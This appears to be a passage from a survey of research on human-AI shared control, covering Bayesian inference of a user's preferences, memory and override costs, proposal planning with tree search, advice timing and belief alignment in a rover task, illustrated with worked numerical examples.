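An AI that can choose its proposals can use them to elicit informative behaviour. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study this in a game where a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds according to a Boltzmann rule. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward so that it can choose its own policy well. They prove that in some games no single fixed policy lets the leader learn enough to do this, even from infinitely many responses.

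The main application is protecting wildlife from poachers. In an invented example, hunting is worth x more to a poacher than staying at home when the ranger patrols the north, and y more when the ranger patrols the south. If the ranger tosses a coin every day, the poacher's behaviour depends only on the average of x and y. A poacher with x = 1 and y = −1 and one with x = −1 and y = 1 both hunt on half of all days, because both averages are zero. Any other fixed patrol plan also reveals only one weighted average, so the ranger has to vary the plan to learn both numbers. Similarly, a car that keeps proposing the same detour gets only combined information about its driver's preferences.

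Bergerault and colleagues give an algorithm that picks informative policies as it learns. After K interactions, the reward the leader loses by relying on its estimate is roughly proportional to 1/√K, so cutting the loss to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many interactions, which is a lot to ask of a passenger. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the hardest games. The follower's only limitation in this model is noise, so the guarantee doesn't cover a passenger who gives in to temptation.

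### Tracking many candidate humans at once

Once a designer has chosen a family of models, the AI needs a way to keep a belief over it. The family is infinite, because γ and c_h can take any value within a range. Predicting how a human with particular values would respond also means solving that human's own planning problem. Çelikok and colleagues handle both difficulties with particles, which are sampled candidate humans with weights attached:

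1. Before the interaction starts, the AI draws candidate task models and override costs from its prior.
2. It solves each candidate's planning problem and stores their responses to every proposal.
3. When the real human responds, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of that response under the candidate's model.
4. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

For the doughnut simulation, Çelikok and colleagues combined 400 values of γ with five override costs to get 2,000 candidates. For the food-gathering simulation, they combined 12 values of ε with 100 costs to get 1,200.

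A finite set can be enough because many different humans behave identically. On a map with 30 squares and four possible turns, there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, rules for choosing a turn in every square. For each square and proposal, the machine-optimistic human then either accepts or overrides. There are therefore finitely many ways to behave but infinitely many pairs (γ, c_h), so infinitely many pairs must share the same behaviour. Çelikok and colleagues call each group of pairs with the same behaviour a behavioural equivalence class.

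In practice, very few classes may matter. In the doughnut simulation, Çelikok and colleagues use six, one for each combination of low or high γ and low, medium or high c_h. The AI needs at least one candidate from the human's class, but it gains nothing in that task from finding the exact γ.

However, classes depend on the task. Two people whose fear of diagonal moves differs slightly may take the same routes on one map and different routes on another, so an AI that has identified their class on the first map may have to start learning again on the second. A class can also mix people with different goals, who need different help, as in the worked update, where the car only ever makes one proposal. The 2022 simulations avoid mixing goals because the AI knows the goal.

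The machine-optimistic rule also makes the filter vulnerable to human error. Since the modelled human never acts at random, each response has a probability of either 1 or 0 under each candidate. A single slip by a real passenger could therefore reduce the correct candidate's weight to zero, and no later evidence would restore it. A noisy rule would lower the weight without removing the candidate.

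If the surviving candidates are a poor fit, the AI can add new ones by slightly changing the existing ones. It would then have to solve each new candidate's planning problem during the interaction, which may be too slow. Çelikok and colleagues propose training a neural network in advance to predict a candidate's responses from its parameters. They didn't need the network in either of their main simulations.

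### Inferring how much a user forgets

Memory is harder to infer than γ or c_h, because the AI has to track what the person currently remembers as well as how quickly they forget. Zhu, Katt and Kaski give a method for this in *More Than Irrational*, but they study only simulated users.

The task is a T-shaped maze. The user starts in a hallway and should first look into a room at the bottom, which contains an object such as a ball. They should then walk to whichever end of the crossbar has the same object. The user sees only the nine squares around them, so they have to remember the object on the way. Reaching the correct end earns up to 1, with a deduction for time taken, and reaching the wrong end earns nothing.

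At every step, each sighting of the object stored in memory has a probability θ of being replaced by a blank. At θ = 0.4, one sighting has a 36% chance of surviving two rounds of decay. With three sightings of the same age, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.64³, or about 74%, so taking a longer look helps.

The user recalculates their belief at every step from everything they still remember. The usual update, which combines the previous belief with the latest observation, would keep conclusions drawn from observations the user has forgotten. After recalculating, the user acts, with some noise, on the best policy for someone with their memory decay rate. Zhu, Katt and Kaski computed these policies in advance for 11 decay rates from 0 to 1.

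The resulting behaviour looks plausible. With θ = 0, the user takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the correct end. At 0.4, they look at the object again before leaving. At 0.7, they set off, forget, and go back to check. At 1, they guess without looking. Someone who assumed these users had perfect memory might think the third was indecisive and the fourth careless, although each is doing the best they can with the memory they have.

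#### The nested particle filter

The AI watches the user's actions and sees the same observations, but it knows neither θ nor which memories have survived. The number of possible memory histories grows so quickly with time that exact inference is impractical. A nested particle filter approximates it with two layers of particles. Each outer particle is a candidate decay rate, and it has its own set of inner particles, which are possible states of the user's memory given that rate. After every action, the filter does the following:

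1. It applies one more step of random decay to each inner memory, using the decay rate of its outer particle.
2. It calculates what a user with that memory would believe.
3. It calculates how likely such a user would be to take the action that the real user took, and multiplies the inner particle's weight by that probability.
4. It multiplies each outer particle's weight by the sum of its updated inner weights, then rescales both layers.

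Suppose the user has seen the ball and now walks back to the room. Under a forgetting rate of θ = 0, every inner memory still contains the ball, so going back is very unlikely and that rate loses weight. Under θ = 0.7, many of the inner memories no longer contain the ball, so going back makes sense and that rate gains weight.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski ran the filter for 100 steps at a time, spread over several trips through the maze, with users at all 11 decay rates and five random seeds. They measured the gap between the true rate and the mean of the filter's belief. The gap fell from its value after the first step by 90% after 45 steps and by 95% after 78, and ended at about 0.009. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips. The filter converged more slowly and ended with a larger error for the noisiest users they tried.

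In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the belief was for a time split mainly between 0.4 and 0.6, because users with those rates often act alike. More steps resolved the uncertainty, since the two rates predict slightly different behaviour and the differences add up. Waiting couldn't help the car in the worked update, because both of its remaining hypotheses gave exactly the same probability to every response.

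This is good evidence that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but those assumptions make the task easier than it would be with real people. The filter was given the layout of the maze, the user's goal and the way memory decays, and the true decay rate was always one of its candidates. A real person might go back to the room because they are cautious or were distracted, and a filter with no model of caution or distraction would count both as forgetting. Zhu, Katt and Kaski acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

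#### Choosing between silence and two kinds of hint

They then used the filter in an AI assistant that is given the goal's location and receives a reward when the user reaches it. At each step the assistant can stay silent with no penalty, remind the user of something they saw earlier with a small penalty, or suggest the next action with a larger one. They trained it with reinforcement learning to choose among these options based on its belief about the user's decay rate and current memory. Fixed rules then chose which memory or action to mention.

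The assistant learned to give different help to different users. It rarely intervened for those with a decay rate of 0.3 or less. For users with rates between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more hints of both kinds, and in the example runs the reminders tended to come near the end of a trip, just before the user had to choose a direction. For users at 0.9 and above, it relied more on suggesting actions, because they would probably forget a reminder immediately. For a user who remembered nothing, it waited until the last step and then suggested which way to turn.

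These choices depend on how the simulated users react to hints. The users always believe a reminder, but follow a suggested action only if they are uncertain enough about what to do. The assistant incurs the same penalty for a suggestion whether or not the user follows it, so it has to estimate how confident the user is as well as how much they remember. A user who has forgotten the ball but feels sure of the way would ignore a suggestion, so a reminder would help them more.

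## Choosing what to propose

An AI with a belief about its passenger still has to pick a proposal, and it can't compare every possible future. With 20 combinations of proposal and response at each step, ten steps allow about 10¹³ futures. Çelikok and colleagues therefore have the AI sample futures, using a form of Monte Carlo tree search.

### Searching with simulated passengers

Monte Carlo tree search estimates how good an option is by simulating many futures that begin with it and averaging the results. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, extended it to planners that have to learn the dynamics of a partly hidden world. They called their method BA-POMCP, for Bayes-adaptive partially observable Monte Carlo planning. Çelikok and colleagues adapted it to centaurs. For the car, one decision goes as follows:

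1. Draw a state of the world and a candidate passenger from the current belief. The passenger stays the same for the whole simulation.
2. Choose a proposal, look up whether this passenger would accept it, and move the simulated car accordingly. Repeat this from the new position.
3. On reaching a sequence of events that no earlier simulation has produced, add it to the tree and estimate the remaining reward with a quick rule.
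4. Add the simulated total to the running average of every proposal along the way.
5. After a set number of simulations, make the real proposal with the highest average.
6. Observe the real passenger's response, reweight the candidates, and start again.

In step 2, the search picks the proposal a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c √(log(N(h) + 1) / N(h, a))

Here h is the history of proposals and observations so far, and Q(h, a) is the running average for a after h. N(h) counts the simulations that have reached h, and N(h, a) counts those that then tried a. The second term is large for proposals the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight. The search therefore spends most of its time on promising proposals but keeps checking the others.

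At the junction from the first section, the short road is worth 7 if the passenger leaves the wheel alone and 2 if they stop for a doughnut, while the detour is worth 5. If half the sampled passengers stop, the short road averages 4.5, so the car proposes the detour. If one in five stops, the short road averages 6, so the car proposes it instead.

The search accounts for what the car will learn, even though each simulation treats its passenger as known, because it averages results over all the simulated passengers who share a history. In the earlier back-road example, the car assigned probability 0.6 to its passenger being patient. Patient passengers overrode the proposal 10% of the time and impatient ones 80%. In 100 simulations of that proposal, about 6 patient and 32 impatient passengers override it. About 84% of the passengers in the branch after an override are therefore impatient, which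 matches Bayes' rule. The search then looks for the next proposal that does best with that group, without computing a new belief inside the simulation.

Root sampling fixes the unknown part at the start of a simulation, which is the root of the tree. In the basic version of BA-POMCP, each simulation copies the AI's whole table of counts and raises a count after every simulated event. With root sampling, the simulation draws one complete set of probabilities from the counts and uses it throughout, so it doesn't need to copy the table.

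Katt and colleagues prove that the two versions converge to the same solution as the number of simulations grows. For example, suppose the car starts with one count for acceptance and one for override. If it updates the counts as it goes, the probability of two overrides in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Under root sampling, it draws an override rate p uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps it fixed, so the probability of two overrides is the average of p², which is also 1/3. The proof extends this equality to whole histories.

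They tested the running time on a simulated computer network whose machines fail at random, where the agent can check or reboot one machine at a time. The basic version needed more than four seconds for 1,000 simulations with 200,000 counts. Root sampling combined with two other shortcuts handled up to five million counts in under five seconds, and the shortcuts didn't noticeably change the quality of the plans. (On a tiny task with two doors and a tiger, root sampling made the planner slightly slower, because there was hardly anything to copy.)

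In the centaur version, the fixed quantity is a candidate human's subjective task model, so simulating a response only requires looking up that candidate's stored answer. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) adds that the complexity of this kind of search doesn't depend on the number of states. However, the search is guaranteed to find a good plan only as the number of simulations approaches infinity, and in practice that number is limited.

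### The doughnut trip

Çelikok and colleagues ran two experiments with simulated humans, using 19 random seeds for each. The first, called Food Truck, is the trip to the vegan restaurant. Entering the restaurant gives a reward of −10, and leaving it one step later gives +20. The simulated passenger discounts hyperbolically with γ = 7.5, steep enough to make them stop at the doughnut shop when they drive themselves. The car is given the destination but has to infer γ and the override cost c_h over repeated trips.

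| Override cost (c_h) | Passenger's response | Route the pair settles on |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.01) | Overrides the car whenever they disagree | The tempting route, with a doughnut stop |
| Medium (0.21) | Overrides the shortest route but accepts the detour | The detour, two steps longer |
| High (0.4 or more) | Accepts the shortest route | The shortest route, past the shop |

In the medium case, the car proposes the shortest route on the first trips, and the passenger takes the wheel. That override changes the car's belief, so it proposes the detour on later trips. The passenger earns far more undiscounted reward than they would on their own. When the passenger's γ is 0.5 or less, the car takes the shortest route and the passenger never overrides it, because the two agree.

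Up to a cost of 0.2 the car can't help this passenger at all, and from 0.21 it can. These costs are small compared with the reward of 20 because the passenger discounts steeply. At γ = 7.5, a reward of 20 that is ten steps away is worth only about 0.26 to the passenger.

The result also means that the car can help only a passenger who finds overriding it a nuisance. Someone with the same weakness for doughnuts who doesn't mind taking the wheel ends up where they would have gone alone. A passenger who finds overriding a great nuisance rides past the shop still wanting a doughnut, because stopping the car is too much trouble. This is the best of the three outcomes by undiscounted sum, and the passenger would agree while still far from the shop but would disagree at the corner.

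The usual quick rule in step 3 is to act at random until the simulation ends, but a randomly driven car rarely finds the vegan restaurant, so the search would have needed a great many simulations. Çelikok and colleagues instead scored positions by their distance from the restaurant. This is fair because the car knows its destination, but a task without such an obvious measure of progress would be harder.

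### Gathering food, and being wrong about it

The second experiment, Food Shelter, lasts 100 steps. Food appears on random squares of a grid and is worth 1. The shelter collapses with probability 0.1, and each step then subtracts 0.1 until someone visits its square to rebuild it. The simulated human has the exaggerated fear of moves described earlier, at ε = 0.45, and so thinks diagonal moves always fail. Their override cost is only 0.05, and each override also subtracts 0.2 from the AI's return.

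Çelikok and colleagues compared four ways of playing:

- The human follows their own plan without an AI.
- A naive AI proposes what it would do if it were alone.
- An ideal AI knows ε and c_h from the start and plans around them.
- The centaur's AI starts with an even belief over ε from 0 to 0.45 and c_h from 0 to 0.5.

The centaur's AI identified the human in about ten steps, and its return stayed above those of the naive AI and the human alone. It gained by finding squares where the human would not override a diagonal move. Because the override cost was only 0.05, the human must have thought a failed move on those squares would hardly matter.

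The next experiment swapped the two models, so that the human was right about the moves and the AI had the exaggerated fear. The naive AI did very badly, because the human kept overriding it and each override carried a penalty of 0.2. The human alone did best. The ideal AI and the centaur's AI came close to the human's return, even though neither had a correct model of the task. Each could predict which proposals the human would override, and avoided the penalty by proposing what the human wanted.

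Çelikok and colleagues describe this as the human teaching the AI a better policy. The AI learns what to propose but doesn't correct its faulty model of the moves, so it would presumably go back to its bad plan if the human left. This learning also depends on the penalty for overrides, because the AI would otherwise have no reason to change its proposals.

In a third version, both models were correct. The centaur's AI did about as well as the human, but the naive AI did worse, even though its model agreed with the human's. Its search didn't find the exact best moves with the number of simulations available. An AI that predicts the human's overrides has some protection against its own poor planning if the human plans better.

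In all of these runs, the simulated humans followed the machine-optimistic rule exactly and the AI's candidates covered them well, so the experiments test the inference and the search under favourable conditions. They also do not show whether the AI gains anything by choosing proposals for what it will learn from them. The car learned about its passenger from an override of a proposal it would have made anyway.

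### Proposals that are hard to judge

Zhu and colleagues designed a test of that question, in the setting where a person accepts or rejects an AI's edits. Their starting point is that people can't judge every proposal equally well. A programmer may reject a sweeping rewrite of their code that would improve it, because checking it would take all afternoon, and accept a small patch that does less. In their model, the probability of acceptance is

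P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)])

ΔV is how much more the person values the proposed draft than the current one, and d is the size of the change. The function g converts d into the burden of evaluating the change, ρ is how heavily that burden weighs on this person, and κ measures how consistently they respond. The AI starts without knowing ρ, κ or the person's preferences.

In a centaur, a tired passenger lets the car's proposal through when overriding it takes effort, whereas a tired programmer keeps the old code when accepting an AI's edit takes effort. An AI that proposes edits therefore has to make them easy to check, while a centaur's AI can get a proposal past a human who hasn't looked at it closely.

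Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a change of size t brings a gain of t and has an evaluation cost of 0.5t², with κ = 1. The gain equals the cost at t = 2, a boundary they call the acceptance frontier. At that size, the person is as likely to accept the change as to reject it. Above it, the person is more likely to reject the change.

To find which proposals teach the AI most about ρ, they use Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of a response depends on a parameter. Let p be the probability of acceptance. A small increase in ρ changes p at the rate −κ g p(1 − p). Squaring this rate and dividing by the variance of the response, p(1 − p), gives the information:

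I = κ² g² p(1 − p)

In the example, g is t², so the information is t⁴ p(1 − p).

| Size of change (t) | Gain | Evaluation cost | P(accept) | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

The information peaks near t = 3, where the person accepts only about 18% of the time. An example with two people, one with ρ = 0.3 and one with ρ = 0.7, shows why. At t = 1 they accept 67% and 57% of the time, so a response gives the AI little evidence about which of them it is dealing with. At t = 3 they accept 57% and 4% of the time, so a response separates them much better. At much larger t both nearly always reject, and a response again gives little evidence.

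Zhu and colleagues prove that the peak lies on the side where rejection is more likely, as long as the burden of evaluation keeps growing and eventually outpaces the gain. A proposal on the frontier is more informative than any proposal the person would probably accept, because both g and the variance are larger there. A slightly larger proposal is even more informative, because g² is still rising while the variance, which is at its maximum on the frontier, hardly changes.

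This doesn't mean that the AI should aim for rejection, because information about ρ is useful only if it changes a later proposal, and a rejected edit uses up one of the AI's turns. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the result to explain why an AI has to plan, but leave Fisher information out of the planner's objective.

### Looking two proposals ahead

Their planner, Prose-Plan, considers every possible first proposal s̃ from the current draft s. For each one, it works out the beliefs it would hold after an acceptance and after a rejection, b^acc and b^rej, and finds the best second proposal in each case:

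Q₂(s, b, s̃) = P(accept) · max Q₁(s̃, b^acc, ·) + P(reject) · max Q₁(s, b^rej, ·)

Q₁ is the expected value of the draft after one more proposal, computed the same way but without a further step. The planner checks every combination rather than sampling. This is feasible only for small tasks, because the work grows with the square of the number of possible proposals. The larger task has only 19 drafts, yet one decision takes about 1.5 million elementary steps.

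In that task, drafts are points on a tree. A corridor of two steps leads from the start to four branches, each four steps long, and the user wants to reach the end of one particular branch. Moving along the corridor is worth a little to every user. Each step along the right branch is worth 2, and each step along a wrong one subtracts 3. The AI gets five proposals, and the burden of evaluation is the squared distance.

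When the evaluation cost is high (ρ = 0.30), proposing the right endpoint immediately asks the user to evaluate six steps at once. The gain is 9.5 and the evaluation cost is 10.8, so even a user who wants exactly that result accepts only 21% of the time. If the AI first proposes the beginning of the right branch, the user accepts 69% of the time, and then accepts the remaining three steps 96% of the time. A good AI therefore splits the change into two proposals, but it also has to find out which branch is right.

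Zhu and colleagues compared Prose-Plan with several simpler planners over 200 runs. Two of them maximise the value of the proposed draft without modelling the chance of rejection. One can propose drafts at any distance, and the other is limited to four steps. Two "myopic" planners model rejection but look only one proposal ahead. The first assumes a typical user, and the second infers the individual's ρ and κ. The "frozen" planner looks two proposals ahead but plans as if it would learn nothing from the first response, although it does learn from real responses. The comparison also includes an oracle with complete information about the user.

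| Planner | Runs that reached the user's goal |
|---|---|
| Value only, with or without a distance limit | 0% |
| Random proposals | 9.5% |
| Myopic, typical user | 20.0% |
| Myopic, inferred user | 21.5% |
| Prose-Plan | 51.5% |
| Frozen belief, two proposals ahead | 76.5% |
| Oracle | 99.0% |

The value-only planners stayed in the corridor, where the drafts are safe but not what the user wants. The myopic planners kept proposing the ends of branches, six steps away, and on most turns users rejected more than 90% of these proposals. Prose-Plan's proposals started four steps away and were about two steps away by its fourth turn, when users accepted 66% of them.

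But the frozen planner beat Prose-Plan by 25 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues report this comparison in an appendix, and explain that real responses in the corridor are informative whatever the AI proposes, so planning for information is partly redundant. That would explain a tie better than a large loss. Averaged over users drawn from its prior, a planner that looked ahead to the end of the task would do at least as well as one that ignored future learning. But Prose-Plan looks only two proposals ahead in a task with five, and it was tested on a user near the costly end of its prior. Either could explain the loss, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

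Prose-Plan also gave no advantage over the best myopic planner at a moderate evaluation cost (ρ = 0.18), where users could judge distant proposals well enough. Nor did it give an advantage when the shared corridor was worth more, because safe proposals then gave most of the value. Prose-Plan helps when large changes are hard to judge and small generic ones don't get the user what they want.

#### When a rejection is worth having

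A second task isolates planning for information. The AI has two proposals, and there are two possible goals. The user's preferred goal is worth 5 and the other 4, so both look attractive. Each goal has a halfway draft on the way to it, worth 1 if it leads to the preferred goal and −3 if it leads to the other.

The AI learns little by proposing a goal straight away, because the user accepts the right one 95% of the time and the wrong one 88% of the time. A wrong goal is also hard to undo once accepted. Moving to the right one gains only 1 and has an evaluation cost of 8, so the user will almost certainly refuse. A halfway draft is a poor result in itself, but the AI learns more by proposing it, because the user accepts it 62% of the time if it leads to the right goal and only 3% of the time otherwise. If the user rejects it, the AI's belief that they want the other goal rises from 50% to about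 72%, and the AI still has one proposal left.

Prose-Plan proposed a halfway draft first in every run and reached the right goal in 81.5% of them. The frozen planner and the myopic planner that infers the user went straight for a goal every time and succeeded in 55.5% and 55.0% of runs. The frozen planner looks as far ahead as Prose-Plan, so the difference comes from planning for what the first response will reveal. When Zhu and colleagues raised the value of the wrong halfway draft from −3 to −1, a response revealed less and Prose-Plan stopped proposing a halfway draft first.

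This is clean evidence for the mechanism, but the task was built to show it. The gain in success looks large because the wrong goal counts as a failure, even though the user values it at 4 out of 5. The average value of the final draft rose only from 4.54 to 4.73. The simulated users also followed the response model that the planner assumed. Distance on a small graph is a rough stand-in for how hard a change is to check, and Zhu and colleagues expect the right measure to vary by task. In code, it may depend on how many other parts of the program a change affects.

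### When to say nothing

An AI can also lose its influence by offering help too often. *When not to help* gives the example of a driver who has parked in their own garage countless times but still hears collision warnings all the way in. The driver learns to ignore the warnings, including the ones that matter.

In its model, a person makes a series of decisions, some in familiar situations and some in unfamiliar ones. Alone, they are always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Advice is always correct, and the person follows it with probability θ, their engagement. Engagement changes after each decision:

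- If the AI gave advice and the person would have been right without it, θ falls to 0.7θ.
- If the advice prevented a mistake, or the person ignored it and made one, θ rises by 0.3(1 − θ).
- If the AI stayed silent, θ stays the same after a correct decision and rises by 0.3(1 − θ) after a mistake.

A person who starts fully engaged and receives five pieces of redundant advice in a row ends with θ at about 0.17. In an unfamiliar situation, advice then gives them a 42% chance of being right, down from 100%. The AI receives a reward of 1 for each correct decision and no penalty for speaking. Silence can increase the total reward only because redundant advice makes the person less likely to listen later, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for interrupting.

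The AI can't observe θ, so it keeps a belief over 20 levels of engagement. Before each decision, it compares speaking with staying silent by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. It works through the possible outcomes, updates its belief after each one, and adds up the discounted rewards.

In a simulation of 100 decisions that switched between familiar and unfamiliar situations every 20 steps, people decided correctly 91% of the time with this planner, 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice. The planner gave no advice in familiar situations, which kept engagement high for the unfamiliar ones. In a wider set of simulations that varied one parameter at a time, the planner's lead over constant advice was usually smaller and its lead over no advice was usually larger.

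| Setting | Planned advice | Constant advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Engagement changes slowly (0.1 instead of 0.3) | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| Engagement changes quickly (0.5) | 86.4% | 84.9% | 65.1% |
| Person is right 80% of the time in familiar situations | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |
| Situation switches half the time (default 10%) | 77.1% | 76.9% | 65.3% |

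Constant advice does better than the garage example suggests, because people in the model recover quickly. Someone who has stopped listening makes a few mistakes in an unfamiliar situation and starts listening again. After three mistakes in a row, engagement rises from zero to about 0.66. When engagement changes slowly, recovery takes longer and silence is more valuable. If people are right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, the planner always gives advice, because the advice is useful often enough to keep them listening. If they are right 90% of the time, the planner still gives advice only half the time.

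At most settings, the planner gave advice about half the time, and about half the situations were unfamiliar. An AI with a fixed rule of advising only in unfamiliar situations might do just as well, but the simulations don't include one. They therefore support selective advice more clearly than they support planning. The model also assumes that people can tell whether they would have been right without the advice, which is doubtful because someone who follows a warning rarely finds out what would have happened otherwise. *When not to help* reports no data from real people and leaves testing these assumptions to future work.

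The AI in a centaur has to propose something at every step, so the closest it can come to staying silent is to propose what the human would have done anyway and save disagreements for the steps where they matter. Çelikok and colleagues' simulated passengers give the car no lasting reason to do this, because their override cost stays the same however many pointless detours they have sat through. A real passenger might become quicker to override the car. The framework could represent this by making the override cost depend on a hidden level of trust.

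## When human and AI hold different beliefs about the facts

In the doughnut and food-gathering simulations, both players could always see the whole state of the world. When part of it is hidden, each player acts on a belief about the state, and the two beliefs can differ even after the same actions and observations. Çelikok and colleagues call this the belief alignment problem. As a result, a human and an AI with the same goal may disagree about what to do.

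The human and the AI may reach different beliefs if they have different models of how the world changes, if they trust the same observation to different degrees, or if one updates its beliefs less carefully, as a forgetful user does. Çelikok and colleagues focus on differences in trust, which they analyse mathematically but did not simulate.

### The rover and its sensor

Their example is RockSample, the rover task from the first section, which Smith and Simmons described in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2012). The rover knows where the rocks are, but each is good or bad with equal probability. Picking up a good rock earns 10 and picking up a bad one subtracts 10. Moving and measuring subtract nothing, but each takes a step, and the discount factor is 0.95. According to *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), the sensor's accuracy at distance d is

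(1 + 2^(−d/d₀)) / 2

The sensor is always right when the rover is on top of the rock, and little better than chance from far away. The constant d₀ sets how quickly its accuracy falls with distance.

Suppose a rock is five squares away. The AI thinks the sensor is 95% accurate at that distance, which is correct, and the human thinks it is 55% accurate. (In the formula, d₀ is about 33 squares for the AI and 1.5 for the human.) One "good" reading raises the AI's belief that the rock is good from 0.5 to 0.95, but the human's only to 0.55. For the human, each "good" reading multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each "bad" one divides them by the same number. A belief of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, so the human needs 15 more "good" readings than "bad" ones to reach it. If the rock is good, that takes about 17 readings on average at the sensor's true accuracy.

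The human may let a proposal through before then, if overriding it is enough trouble. Suppose the rover has reached the rock and the AI proposes picking it up. A human with belief p that the rock is good expects 20p − 10 from picking it up now, and 9.5p from measuring first and picking it up one step later if it is good. Ignoring the other rocks, the perceived loss from accepting is 10 − 10.5p, or about 4.2 at p = 0.55. With an override cost of 1, the human accepts once p reaches 0.86, which takes nine more good readings than bad. With no override cost, they need all 15.

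This disagreement is easy to settle, because the rover is already on the rock and one more reading takes a single step. Disagreements about rocks the AI would skip are harder. After one "bad" reading, the AI gives the rock a 5% chance of being good, while the human gives it 45% and wants to check it. Çelikok and colleagues consider having the rover move closer before measuring, but warn that the human may still find those readings too noisy. The table shows this for a rock five squares off the rover's route, where the AI has to bring the human's estimate down to 5%.

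| Where the rover measures from | Accuracy, according to the human | How many more bad readings than good | Average steps, including the drive there and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 squares away | 55% | 15 | 16.7 |
| 3 squares away | 63% | 6 | 10.4 |
| 1 square away | 82% | 2 | 10.0 |
| On the rock | 100% | 1 | 11.0 |

Convincing the human while staying on the route takes longer than driving to the rock, which the human originally wanted to do. The best compromise saves one step. The AI on its own would have taken one reading and moved on.

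### What brings two beliefs together

Çelikok and colleagues measure disagreement as the KL divergence of the AI's belief from the human's, KL(b_m ‖ b_h). This divergence can change twice in each step, once when the state of the world changes and once when an observation arrives.

Their Lemma 6.3 shows that an action leaves the divergence between the two beliefs unchanged if the dynamics are deterministic and no two states lead to the same next state. Such an action only relabels the states, so "rover at the start, rock good" becomes "rover one square east, rock good" and keeps its probability. In matrix terms, a deterministic transition matrix of full rank is a permutation matrix, and reordering both beliefs in the same way can't change the divergence between them. Moving the rover therefore never brings the players closer to agreement by itself.

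An action that merges states can bring beliefs together. In Smith and Simmons's version of the task, picking up a good rock turns it bad (a detail missing from Çelikok and colleagues' description), so a good rock and a bad one end up the same. The players might have had beliefs of 0.95 and 0.55 beforehand, but afterwards both are certain that the rock is bad. This agreement would come too late to help, though, since they disagreed about whether to pick up the rock. Merging also has no effect on the disagreement if the players already agree about the relative probabilities of the merged states.

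Theorem 6.4 covers the move and the observation together. With some symbols renamed to avoid clashes, it gives this bound on the expected divergence after one step:

E[KL(b_m′ ‖ b_h′)] ≤ (1 − α) KL(b_m ‖ b_h) + 3v√ε − (v · KL(b_m ‖ b_h) / (√2 log(1/p_min)))²

- α is the mixing rate, the smallest overlap between the places that any two states can lead to. If a storm reshuffled the rocks with probability 0.3 at every step, α would be 0.3, and the move alone would cut the divergence by at least 30%, because both players' old beliefs would matter less. In RockSample, α is 0.
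- v is the value of observation, which measures how well the observations distinguish the states. It is 0 if they reveal nothing and 1 if they reveal everything. For one reading of one rock, it is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the true sensor has v = 0.9. When the rover doesn't measure, v is 0.
- ε is the error in the human's model of the sensor. It is an upper limit on the KL divergence of the true probabilities of the readings from those the human expects, and here it is about 0.41.
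- p_min is a lower limit on the probability that either player gives to any state.

Çelikok and colleagues conclude that when the AI can't change α, it can align the beliefs only by measuring more, which raises v. But v also multiplies the term for the human's error, so measuring can push the beliefs apart. In the rover example, both players start at 0.5, so their divergence is 0. The divergence rises to 0.41 after one "good" reading and 0.49 after two, so an AI that stops there has made the disagreement worse. If the readings stay "good", the divergence drops below 0.41 only at the fourth and reaches about 0.05 at the fifteenth.

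The bound doesn't guarantee any convergence in this example. The divergence is at most log(1/p_min), so the squared term is at most v²/2. When α is 0, the bound can be lower than the current divergence only if ε is below v²/36. For v = 0.9 this threshold is 0.0225, so a human who underrates the sensor would have to believe it is at least about 89% accurate. The bound is also loose, allowing a divergence of 1.73 after the first reading when the actual divergence is 0.41.

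The theorem as printed also needs a correction, because the proof applies the squared term to the beliefs before the move instead of the beliefs after it. This makes no difference in RockSample while the rover is only driving and measuring, because those actions leave the divergence unchanged. But if a storm reshuffled all the rocks at every step and the human was right about the sensor, the first two terms would be 0 and the formula would give a negative limit, which is impossible for a KL divergence.

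The beliefs may converge faster than this upper bound implies, so the bound can't show that alignment isn't worthwhile. The evidence for that claim is the RockSample example. The theorem also assumes that the centaur's policy is fixed, while an AI that is learning about the human keeps changing its proposals. It also assumes that the AI is right about the sensor. If the human were right instead, bringing their belief closer to the AI's could mislead them.

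### Getting the human to trust the sensor

An AI first has to notice that the human's beliefs differ from its own. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (2021) gives an algorithm for a related problem, where teammates see the same things but may estimate something hidden differently. The coach infers from their actions whether their estimates match, assuming it knows each person's policy. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (2023) similarly infers beliefs in a simulated search-and-rescue task, so that an agent could step in when a teammate is mistaken. The rover's AI could learn about the human's beliefs from overrides, since a human who drives to a rock after a "bad" reading probably doesn't trust the sensor.

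The obvious remedy is for the AI to explain its plan. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) treats an explanation as a set of changes to the human's model that bring the AI's plan closer to optimal in that model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses a stricter definition, which requires the plan to be optimal in the updated model. To find an explanation, the AI searches through the facts it could tell the human, and it needn't tell them everything. If the human's override cost is 1, raising their estimate of the sensor's accuracy from 55% to 86% is enough for them to accept a pick-up after one "good" reading. In the studies reported in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), people seemed to understand such explanations and thought them necessary.

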